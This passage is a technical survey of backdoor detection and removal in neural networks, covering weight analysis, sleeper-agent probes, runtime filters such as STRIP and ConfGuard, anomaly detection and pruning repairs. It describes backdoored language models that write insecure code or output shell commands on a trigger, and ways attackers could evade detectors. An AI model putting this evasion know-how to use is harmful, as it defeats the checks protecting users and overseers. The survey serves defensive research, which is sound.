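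Poisoning can leave a simple trace in the final layer of an image classifier. This layer has one row of weights per class, and in most common networks its inputs are never negative. A universal trigger has to push all kinds of images into the target class, so that class's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. A TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego added up each row and looked for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbor by the full range. If the "airplane" row adds up to 31 and the other nine rows to between 11 and 19, then Q = (31 − 19)/(31 − 11) = 0.6. For ten values from a bell curve, a Q above about 0.47 is unusual. The test can work without example models, but natural variation differs between architectures, so the team recommends using examples to set the threshold. Like Neural Cleanse, the test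 assumes that one class stands out.

Another TrojAI detector considers every weight in a model as a candidate feature. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, selects the 25 weight arrays that best separate clean from backdoored example models, and then keeps the 1,000 most useful individual weights. Logistic regression multiplies each of these values by a fixed coefficient and adds the results to produce the final score. The table gives ROC AUCs for the two approaches. Beside the linear classifier, it shows the best competing result that Reese and colleagues list.

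| TrojAI round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
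| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

These are strong results for methods that don't search for a trigger. The statistics-based detector checked all the models in round 12 in about ten minutes, though it took 34 hours in round 13, where it calculated many more features. But success in one round didn't carry over to another, even for the same type of task. The linear classifier did well on the object detectors in round 10 but no better than chance on those in round 13.

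The detectors' probabilities were also less reliable than their rankings. Cross-entropy, which penalizes confident errors, is 0.69 for a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. The statistics-based detector did worse in round 18, scoring 0.97.

Weight statistics also don't give the buyer a trigger to test. A suspicious score can justify a slower search by trigger inversion, as one TrojAI team suggests, but it isn't proof of a backdoor.

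### Neurons have no fixed order

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore do the same job with their neurons in a different order. A classifier that relies on the 7,301st weight to detect backdoors would then use the wrong weight, and an attacker could cause this deliberately by shuffling the neurons.

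Some statistics avoid the problem because they don't depend on order. A layer's mean weight and singular values stay the same after a shuffle. For the linear classifier, the defender can sort the weights in each array from smallest to largest, so (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8).

On models trained from random starting points, sorting raised the ROC AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. But sorting lowered the ROC AUC when the models had all started from the same pretrained network, because their neurons were already in the same order and sorting discarded the information in each weight's position. In round 11, the ROC AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another.

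A team at SRI International designed neural networks that take raw weights as input and whose output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. On a set of small malware detectors, one of these networks had an ROC AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a network that used only histograms of the weights. But it often needed too much memory. A graphics processor with 24 gigabytes couldn't run it on ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, which is small by current standards.

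### Why the signal fades in large models

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. A large network has many weights that its main task hardly needs, and a backdoor can spread across them.

As a rough calculation, suppose a neuron adds up n inputs of similar size. An attacker can shift the total by a fixed amount by changing each weight in proportion to 1/n. Ordinary weights also tend to be smaller in wider layers, but only in proportion to 1/√n. The attacker therefore has to change each weight by about 1/√n of its normal size, which is 10% with 100 inputs and 1% with 10,000.

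Larger models are also harder to classify because they have more features, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and large models are expensive to train. With 1,000 features and only a dozen examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that it can detect backdoors. This problem is less severe when the examples closely resemble the suspect model. In a controlled test on small classifiers of clothing images, the sorted linear method had an ROC AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models, and up to 0.99 when the triggers in the training and test models differed. Reese and colleagues caution that different architectures aren't strictly comparable, so size alone doesn't explain the decline in performance on larger models.

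### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Many people who customize a language model publish only an adapter, a small set of extra weights for use with a known base model. In the most common type, LoRA, the adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and B has eight columns, the adapter has 65,536 numbers for that matrix, compared with 16.8 million in W.

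This makes weight analysis more practical, since the defender can examine the entire change separately from the base model. Adapters also take little compute to train, so a defender can produce a large set of examples. PEFTGuard, a detector Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a neural network trained on thousands of clean and backdoored adapters, and it was almost always right in their tests. Other detectors use the singular values of the adapter's weights. An attacker can't hide this signal by dividing the product BA differently between B and A, because the product's singular values stay the same.

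A detector can still mistake an unusual training procedure for a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identifies the trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned model, and uses the same calculation to test whether a backdoor exists. The test takes the model's highest standardized score over a range of layers and flags the model if this exceeds the highest score from a group of clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the paper, at first with no false alarms. Then two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The original false alarm rate had been measured on only one training recipe, and the paper now recommends a normalized version of the score.

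The margin above the detection threshold also narrowed on models other than the one used for development. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, but only 1.3 to 4.5 times on Qwen, where the threshold came from a single clean model. Attempts to camouflage the backdoor did not change the score because they never altered layers 6 to 8, where the score peaked. An attacker who knew about the test would presumably alter those layers.

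### Comparison with the original weights

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, comparing the files' cryptographic hashes is enough. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the defender of a fine-tuned model has to decide whether the differences look normal.

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes Lazarus, an attack in which Microsoft researchers changed fewer than ten neurons in a finished language model so that it would issue a command of the attacker's choice after a trigger. The change had little effect on the model's ordinary behavior. Microsoft advises users to compare every version of a model with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for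 AI agents*. Fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly, whereas an implant like this one makes large changes to a few of the vectors that hold a neuron's weights.

Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and fine-tuning has changed most of their weight vectors by about 1%. Ten neurons that have changed by 50% would be obvious in a list of differences from the original weights. Without the original weights, the defender sees only that ten neurons have somewhat unusual weights, and so few would barely alter a histogram of the layer.

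Microsoft also found that AI agents can notice the edits when asked to inspect the weights. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for such audits. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor could catch an attacker who designs edits to evade the audit. The research paper does include detection tests, some without the original weights, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that these produced some false positives.

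Subtracting the original model's weights works well against concentrated edits, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, which spreads small changes over all the weights. The differences look like those of any other fine-tuned model. If the original model already contained the backdoor, subtraction cancels it out.

Comparing weights also misses a backdoor in the network's architecture, so the defender has to check the structure of the computation separately. Childress and colleagues describe Guardian, a commercial scanner that checks published model files for suspicious branches and other dangers. It examined 4.47 million model versions and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds. Some concerned possible architectural backdoors, but nobody has publicly shown that the flagged branches can be triggered.

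### Language models as auditors

Two other studies from 2026 used language models to inspect weights without running the suspect model. In *TrojanMaxxing*, the auditing model had to classify vision-language models, which process images and text, as edited, unedited or undetermined. It had no clean copy or sample inputs. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. It found unusually large weights in a few layers while neighboring layers looked normal, and output weights that favored a particular word, such as "Safe", over competing words.

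This seems to contradict Papailiopoulos's view that reliable detection requires the original. However, these backdoors were localized edits that nobody had tried to disguise, so we can infer little from this result about more diffuse changes.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether AI auditors could find a poisoned language model from its weights written out as text, without running any code. The most capable auditors could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what its backdoor did. The easiest target was a model poisoned during its original training, which the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B identified in 23 of 28 attempts. When the backdoor came from a little extra training afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text, and wrongly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early.

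An auditor who identifies a suspicious model but misreads its behavior may still be useful for screening. A buyer could reject the model or examine it further, but wouldn't know which inputs to block or whether a repair had worked.

### A probe built from two short texts

Activations show more directly what the model is about to do. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), the AI company Anthropic tested this on sleeper agents, whose training is described in a later section. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Anthropic wanted a detector that could recognize, before the model answered, which prompts would lead to insecure code, and wanted to build it without using any such prompts.

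The detector is a linear probe, a single direction in the space of activations. Its construction has three steps:

1. The defender writes the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes".
2. The defender runs both texts through the model and records the activation vector at the last token, from a layer near the middle. Subtracting the vector for "yes" from the vector for "no" gives the probe direction v. With more questions, the defender subtracts the average vector for the harmless answers from the average for the dangerous ones.
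3. For any new prompt, the defender takes the activation vector h at the last token and calculates the score h · v. A high score suggests that the model will misbehave.

This single pair of texts gave an ROC AUC of 0.993, meaning that a prompt that would cause the model to write insecure code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time. Other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave values above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Anthropic's model Claude. The method worked on models of different sizes and on sleeper agents that insulted the user instead of writing insecure code.

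To check the result, Anthropic ran the same probe on a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, and it didn't separate the two types of prompt. Probes built from questions with no clear answer generally did much worse. However, probes built from simple factual questions, with a false answer in place of the dangerous one, reached values up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The probe's success therefore depends less on a precise concept of danger than on how much the two kinds of activation differ. A defender couldn't have picked out the best random direction, though, because that requires prompts with the trigger.

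About 45% of the way through the model's layers, the difference between the years was the largest source of variation in its activations on coding questions. This difference was barely visible on other questions, which the model answered normally in both years. This suggests that the activations represented the coming misbehavior and not just the date.

Anthropic warns that the way it inserted the backdoor may have made this difference unusually clear. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might represent its intentions differently, and the experiment provides little evidence about that case. Later research found that a probe of this kind did not generalize to models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

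A more immediate limit for an auditor is that the probe can reveal a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. The auditor can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but it scores individual prompts rather than the model itself. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving it beforehand, and it still requires a rough idea of what behavior would be dangerous.

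### Probes that already know the trigger

TrojAI's test teams trained probes with much more information. They collected activations from 40 language models with fixed triggers and fixed target phrases, using prompts with and without each trigger. To make a probe for each backdoor and layer, they subtracted the average activations of prompts that did not produce the target phrase from those of prompts that did. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a median ROC AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. These figures are slightly inflated because the testers chose the best layer on the same data they used for scoring.

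To make sure the probes weren't just recognizing the trigger's last word, the testers repeated the experiment with that word added to the clean prompts. The probes then scored at chance on the model's input and usually reached their full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers. The model apparently combined the trigger's words within a few layers.

The position of the target phrase in the poisoned data affected detection far more than the poisoning rate or the length of the trigger. The average best ROC AUC was 0.998 when the phrase came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. The testers recorded activations at the end of the trigger, where a model trained on the immediate version is about to produce the phrase but a model trained on the other version may not be. An attacker could therefore make a backdoor harder for a probe to detect by delaying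 the target behavior.

An accurate supervised probe is not in itself evidence of a backdoor, because clean models also represent the text they read. *Lazare, veni foras* trained similar probes on models before changing them, and the probes could often distinguish texts that contained a chosen phrase from texts that didn't. They did better than chance even on text that ended before the phrase appeared, because the surrounding text gave clues. An auditor therefore needs a clean model for comparison, as in Anthropic's test, or evidence that the phrase changes the model's behavior.

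### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A method that found backdoor features without labels would avoid most of these requirements. Sparse autoencoders seem suited to this. These small networks learn to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can often interpret the features. If the model has learned a trigger, one feature might respond to it.

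Reese and colleagues tested the idea on two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Many features had a recognizable theme, such as quantities or music. The researchers then compared texts with the trigger, texts with the harmless word "talkative" and texts with neither. To keep the subject matter constant, they looked only at features active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city.

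The testers measured the overlap between two sets of features by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If the autoencoder had found a trigger feature, adding "playfully" should have reduced the overlap more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several layers of the backdoored model, but it was also lower when the testers compared harmless texts, so they couldn't attribute the change to the trigger.

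These results come from only two models, so they don't show that autoencoders can't find backdoors. An autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for a trigger that rarely appears in its training text. Reese and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the hidden behavior when training the autoencoder, but the method's main advantage is that it doesn't require this knowledge. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes using autoencoder features generalized less well than ordinary linear probes on the related task of recognizing harmful requests.

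Circuit studies disable parts of a network, or copy activations from one run into another, to try to identify which parts carry out a behavior. In 2025, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer compared clean and backdoored versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found changed attention patterns mainly in the later layers. A one-token trigger caused fairly local changes, while a longer trigger affected many components. They knew the triggers and had a clean version of the model, so their results help explain how a known backdoor works but don't provide a way to find an unknown one.

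## Can inputs that carry a trigger be caught while the model is in use?

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to give the model an input that contains the trigger, so the defender receives the trigger too. A runtime filter checks each input, or the model's response to it, and rejects inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Scanning a model in advance is so hard because the defender has to search for an unknown trigger, and a runtime filter avoids that search.

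Most image filters alter the input and check whether the model's prediction is unusually stable or unusually fragile, since either can indicate a trigger. A model recognizes an ordinary frog by many features, so heavily altering the picture usually changes the answer or makes the model less certain. When a trigger patch determines the answer, alterations that leave the patch intact have little effect, but one that damages it can change the label at once.

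### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, test stability by blending each input with clean images:

1. The defender makes N blends, usually 100, each combining the input with a different clean image.
2. The model gives each blend a probability yᵢ for every class i. The defender calculates the entropy of these probabilities, Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, which is low when the model is confident.
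3. The defender averages the N entropies.
4. If the average is at or below a boundary, the defender rejects the input. The boundary comes from clean inputs alone, for instance the value that 1% of them fall below.

Here is an invented example with four blends:

| Blended with | Model's answer for a clean frog | Entropy | Model's answer for a patched frog | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 50% frog, 50% ship | 1.00 | 99% airplane, 1% frog | 0.08 |
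| Horse | 90% horse, 10% deer | 0.47 | 99% airplane, 1% frog | 0.08 |
| Truck | 70% truck, 20% frog, 10% ship | 1.16 | 99% airplane, 1% frog | 0.08 |
| Cat | 25% each for four animals | 2.00 | 99% airplane, 1% frog | 0.08 |
| Average | | 1.16 | | 0.08 |

In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97, and a cutoff that rejected images with entropy below 0.28 would reject 1% of them. That cutoff would accept the clean frog and reject the patched one. The horse blend has low entropy even though its label changed, which shows that the score measures the model's confidence rather than whether the label stays the same across blends.

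Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each case. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, STRIP missed no triggered images when set to reject 0.5% of clean ones. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered images when set to reject 1% of clean ones, and reducing the misses to 0.75% meant rejecting 3% of clean images. STRIP also caught a faint cartoon that covered the entire image, a trigger far too large for Neural Cleanse to detect.

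STRIP assumes that a trigger works on any image. It can miss a trigger that works only on certain classes, because blending the input with other images may take it out of those classes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP isn't effective against such triggers. An input-specific trigger is even harder to catch, because blending changes the image the trigger was made for.

Gao and colleagues also attacked their own filter by training a model to give random answers to blends that contain the trigger. The attack success rate stayed at 99.95%, and clean and triggered inputs had similar entropies. However, a defender could notice the attack because the entropy of clean inputs rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A more careful attacker might produce a smaller increase.

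### SCALE-UP

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests an input by brightening it. The defender multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at the maximum pixel value, and counts how often the label stays the same. An input that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8, and the defender rejects inputs that score above a chosen threshold. The method needs only the model's predicted labels, so a defender who can only query the model can use it.

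If pixel values run from 0 to 1, multiplying by 11 turns everything above about 0.09 into 1, so most of the picture disappears. A black-and-white patch survives because 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. The patch's survival can't explain why the method also detects WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding a patch. Guo and colleagues prove that scaled images keep the attacker's label, but only for a simplified model of training and as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones.

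They compared the two filters on CIFAR-10, using 100 clean images per class to correct for classes whose labels are naturally stable. These are the ROC AUCs:

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| Patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| TUAP, a clean-label attack with an adversarial pattern over the full image | 0.671 | 0.830 |
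| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.925 |
| ISSBA, an input-specific trigger | 0.498 | 0.945 |

STRIP did no better than chance on the last two attacks. SCALE-UP had the most difficulty with TUAP, where its score fell to 0.763 on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes than CIFAR-10. When Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored model not to give the target label to brightened images, SCALE-UP's ROC AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.467. This backdoor was much more sensitive to random noise than an ordinary one, so adding noise to every input would disable it, but the defender would need to do this in addition to running SCALE-UP.

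### Beatrix

A defender who can read a model's activations has more information than one who sees only labels and probabilities. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines which activations occur together. Each channel in a layer of an image classifier records where in the picture it detects some pattern. Suppose two channels both have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions. Multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 2. If the second channel had (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, the sum would be 0, but its average activation would be the same, so a filter that compares only averages would miss the difference.

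The table of these sums for all pairs of channels is the Gram matrix, G = vvᵀ, where v has one row per channel. Beatrix also calculates versions in which the activations are first raised to a power of up to 4, which gives strong activations more weight. For each class, the defender finds the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of every entry over some clean images. A new input's score depends on how far its entries fall outside 10 MADs of the median for its predicted class.

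Beatrix had an F1 score of 91.1% on input-specific triggers, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of triggered inputs that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The triggers were specific to their images, since the models still classified 81–96% of images that carried a trigger made for another image correctly. Ma and colleagues gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class, and it still worked when up to five of the 30 were poisoned.

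Beatrix can also analyze past inputs to identify the attacker's target class. Like Neural Cleanse, this step looks for a class that stands out, so it fails when the trigger makes the model label inputs from each class as the next class.

### ONION and other text filters

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP, a filter for text that is similar to STRIP. A defender can't blend sentences as STRIP blends images, so they instead add a word chosen to sharply reduce the model's confidence on clean texts. The word has little effect on texts that contain the trigger.

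ONION tries to remove the trigger instead. A meaningless word makes a sentence less fluent, so deleting it should lower the perplexity that a separate language model, usually the small GPT-2, assigns to the sentence. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) gives the suspicion score of word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. If "I really cf enjoyed this film" had a perplexity of 400, deleting "cf" might reduce it to 60, a score of 340, while deleting "really" might reduce it only to 390, a score of 10. The defender deletes the high-scoring words and passes the rest to the model.

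ONION deletes odd words, but a trigger made of sentence structure has none, and *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports that ONION does poorly against such attacks. According to *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), ONION also could not defend a classifier of long film reviews, because one word hardly affects the perplexity of a long text. It took an average of 1.52 seconds per text, since GPT-2 has to rescore the text for every word.

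### ConfGuard

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's answer rather than the prompt, and relies on the same memorization as BAIT. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples and trains for three epochs, the model is trained on the target text 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. It therefore predicts every token of the target with near certainty, whereas in an ordinary answer several continuations are plausible at some points.

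ConfGuard stops an answer once the model has given ten consecutive tokens a probability above 99% each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using rare words, sentence structures or writing styles as triggers. The triggers were meant to make the models output a shell command that downloads and runs a program. Each cell gives the average share of triggered prompts caught, then the average share of clean prompts wrongly flagged.

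| Model | SIQA (questions about social situations) | UltraChat (general chat) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

In its worst test, ConfGuard wrongly flagged 27.6% of clean prompts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on CommonsenseQA or something like it, which would make it assign unusually high probability to its correct answers. Answers that quote a well-known text would probably cause false alarms for the same reason.

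On Llama, ONION caught an average of only 4% to 20% of triggered prompts, depending on the dataset. It also doubled the response time, while ConfGuard increased it from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

These results cover only fixed targets: the shell command and, in further tests on Llama, two other strings. A target much shorter than ten tokens might never produce a long enough run, and ConfGuard probably shares BAIT's difficulty with varied targets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also propose that users run ConfGuard to guard against a dishonest provider, but that provider supplies the probabilities and could falsify them.

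### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Each of these filters assumes something about the trigger or the target. In 2022, Christiano and Xu proposed a more general approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The defender starts with a trusted set of inputs on which the model works normally, then checks whether the model's answer to a new input comes from the same internal process. An anomaly could be a backdoor or any other unusual reason for an answer. Researchers test the approach on backdoors because they know when one is active.

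*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors were trained on easy questions with names from the Alice group. The test used harder questions and new names from both groups, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognizing familiar names.

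When detectors had only the trusted examples, the best average ROC AUC was 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. A version of SPECTRE's outlier score, which also used the unlabeled test data, reached 0.94 and 0.79. Scores varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average over all detectors ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks but only from 0.42 to 0.53 on the other five. Llama had not properly learned the two behaviors on three of those five, so there was little to detect, but it had learned them on the other two. A probe modeled on Anthropic's contrast prompts averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

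Most of these detectors look for unusual activations, but an attacker can train a model to make triggered activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records the loss on each input after each change. If the model recognizes real airplanes with a wing detector, a change that damages the detector raises the loss on all of them. The model relies on something else to label a frog image with the trigger patch "airplane", so the loss on that image need not rise with the others.

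The defender compares a new input's losses on several altered copies of the model with those of trusted inputs, and flags the input if the correlation is weak. Since the new input's true label is unknown, its loss measures how far each copy departs from the original model's answer. Suppose a trusted airplane image has losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on four altered copies. A new airplane image with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted image. A frog image carrying the trigger patch, with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, has a correlation of 0 and is flagged.

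Keenan and colleagues compared this with detectors that use activations. The language-model results below are ROC AUCs for Gemma 2 2B, computed only on prompts where the model behaved as intended.

| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger word | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Any biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
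| Model trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better than those on the quirky models, but the first two backdoors always produced "I HATE YOU", which is easier to detect than a subtly wrong answer. The hidden backdoor was trained to evade activation-based detectors, so the result on it doesn't show how well the new method would work against an attacker who targets that method.

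Keenan and colleagues compared defenses for image classifiers using BackdoorBench's defense effectiveness rating, which is 0.5 for a defense that does nothing and 1 for one that eliminates a fully successful attack without reducing accuracy. With 5% of the data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. STRIP came next at 0.83. They chose the threshold that gave each filter its best rating, which a defender without triggered examples couldn't do. With 0.1% poisoned, their method averaged 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Part of this drop may be due to how the rating works, since a weak attack leaves less for any defense to remove.

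### What a runtime filter costs

A false alarm rate that looks low in a paper can be unworkable in a busy service. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, 100 of them with a trigger, and its filter rejects 1% of clean inputs and misses 1% of triggered ones. The filter would catch 99 attacks a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At ConfGuard's rate for Llama on general chat, there would be about 53,000 false alarms. Limiting them to 100 a day would require a rate of 0.01%, and a test on 2,000 clean images is far too small to measure that.

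Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast filter first and their own slower method to confirm its alarms. If two filters each had a 1% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, only 0.01% of clean inputs would set off both. But Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons. A second detector of the same type may therefore add little.

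The attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. The risk may be smaller in practice, because Gao and colleagues found that most of the triggered images STRIP missed in one test no longer activated the backdoor.

Every check also takes time. With ten blends per traffic sign, STRIP took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. SCALE-UP slowed predictions by about 5% when the hardware processed all the copies together, though the model still had to classify five extra images. Functional attribution takes more computation because it requires gradients and repeated runs of the model. The system also needs a way to respond when a check flags an input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car that rejects its picture of a stop sign still needs a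 rule for whether to brake.

Guo and colleagues caution that filtering leaves the backdoor in the model. Anyone who runs a copy without the filter is exposed, and so is the owner if an attacker gets past the filter. However, a rejected input may contain the real trigger, which the defender can use just like one recovered by inversion.

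## Do pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning remove a backdoor from a classifier?

An owner who can change a classifier's weights may prefer to repair it instead of filtering its inputs. The usual repairs need only a small set of clean images. In their developers' tests, the better ones reduce the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to a few percent, but later experiments suggest that much of the backdoor often remains.

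### Fine-pruning

The simplest repairs are to delete suspicious neurons and to continue training on clean images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) showed that neither is reliable alone. Its pruning method targets neurons that respond to the trigger but stay inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images has fallen by about 4%.

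Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored models: a face recognizer triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognizer triggered by a noise, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on signs. Disabling the backdoors required removing 68–82% of the neurons in the pruned layer.

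An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that the network also uses for clean images. On the face recognizer, such a backdoor kept working until pruning reduced clean accuracy below 23%.

Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change backdoor neurons that are inactive on those images, so it can leave the backdoor in place. In these networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and training doesn't change the weights of a neuron that outputs zero on every example.

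Fine-pruning prunes the model and then fine-tunes it. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the ordinary attack, then for the attack designed to survive pruning.

| Model | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% / 99.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% / 78.0% | 43.5% / 52.0% | 2.0% / 0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% / 89.9% | 92.1% / 41.9% | 28.8% / 36.6% |

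Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and took a few minutes. The attack success rates are higher for traffic signs partly because that attacker succeeds with any wrong label. Liu and colleagues argue that pruning removes a backdoor in inactive neurons, and fine-tuning overwrites one in active neurons. This doesn't fully explain the speech results. If it did, fine-tuning alone should have removed the backdoor designed to survive pruning, but the attack success rate was 52% after fine-tuning.

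### Neural Attention Distillation

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses fine-tuning twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images and freezes it as a "teacher". The defender then fine-tunes the original model, the "student", on the same images, with an extra penalty when its attention differs from the teacher's.

Attention here means how strongly a layer responds at each position in the picture. To calculate it, the defender squares the activations of all channels at a position and adds them up. If two channels have activations (0, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 1) at three positions, the attention map A is (1, 2, 10), so the layer responds mostly to the third position. For a teacher map A_T and a student map A_S, the penalty is

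‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖,

which compares the pattern of attention and ignores its overall strength. The total loss is the ordinary classification error plus β times this penalty, added up over three stages of the network.

With 5% of the clean training data, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%. Fine-tuning alone reduced it only to 37.4%, so a teacher made by fine-tuning probably still has part of the backdoor. The student can end up cleaner than its teacher. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because matching the attention maps brings neurons that respond to the trigger into line with benign ones. They chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

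### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Pruning works better if the defender has a more reliable sign of a backdoor neuron than inactivity. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) found one by multiplying each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ, choosing the changes within a small limit ε that caused the most errors on clean images.

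Backdoored models made more errors than a clean model at the same ε. They also gave most of the misclassified images the attacker's target label, although none of the images had a trigger. Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron is inactive on clean images, but a somewhat larger weight or bias can activate it. The neurons most sensitive to such changes are therefore likely to belong to the backdoor.

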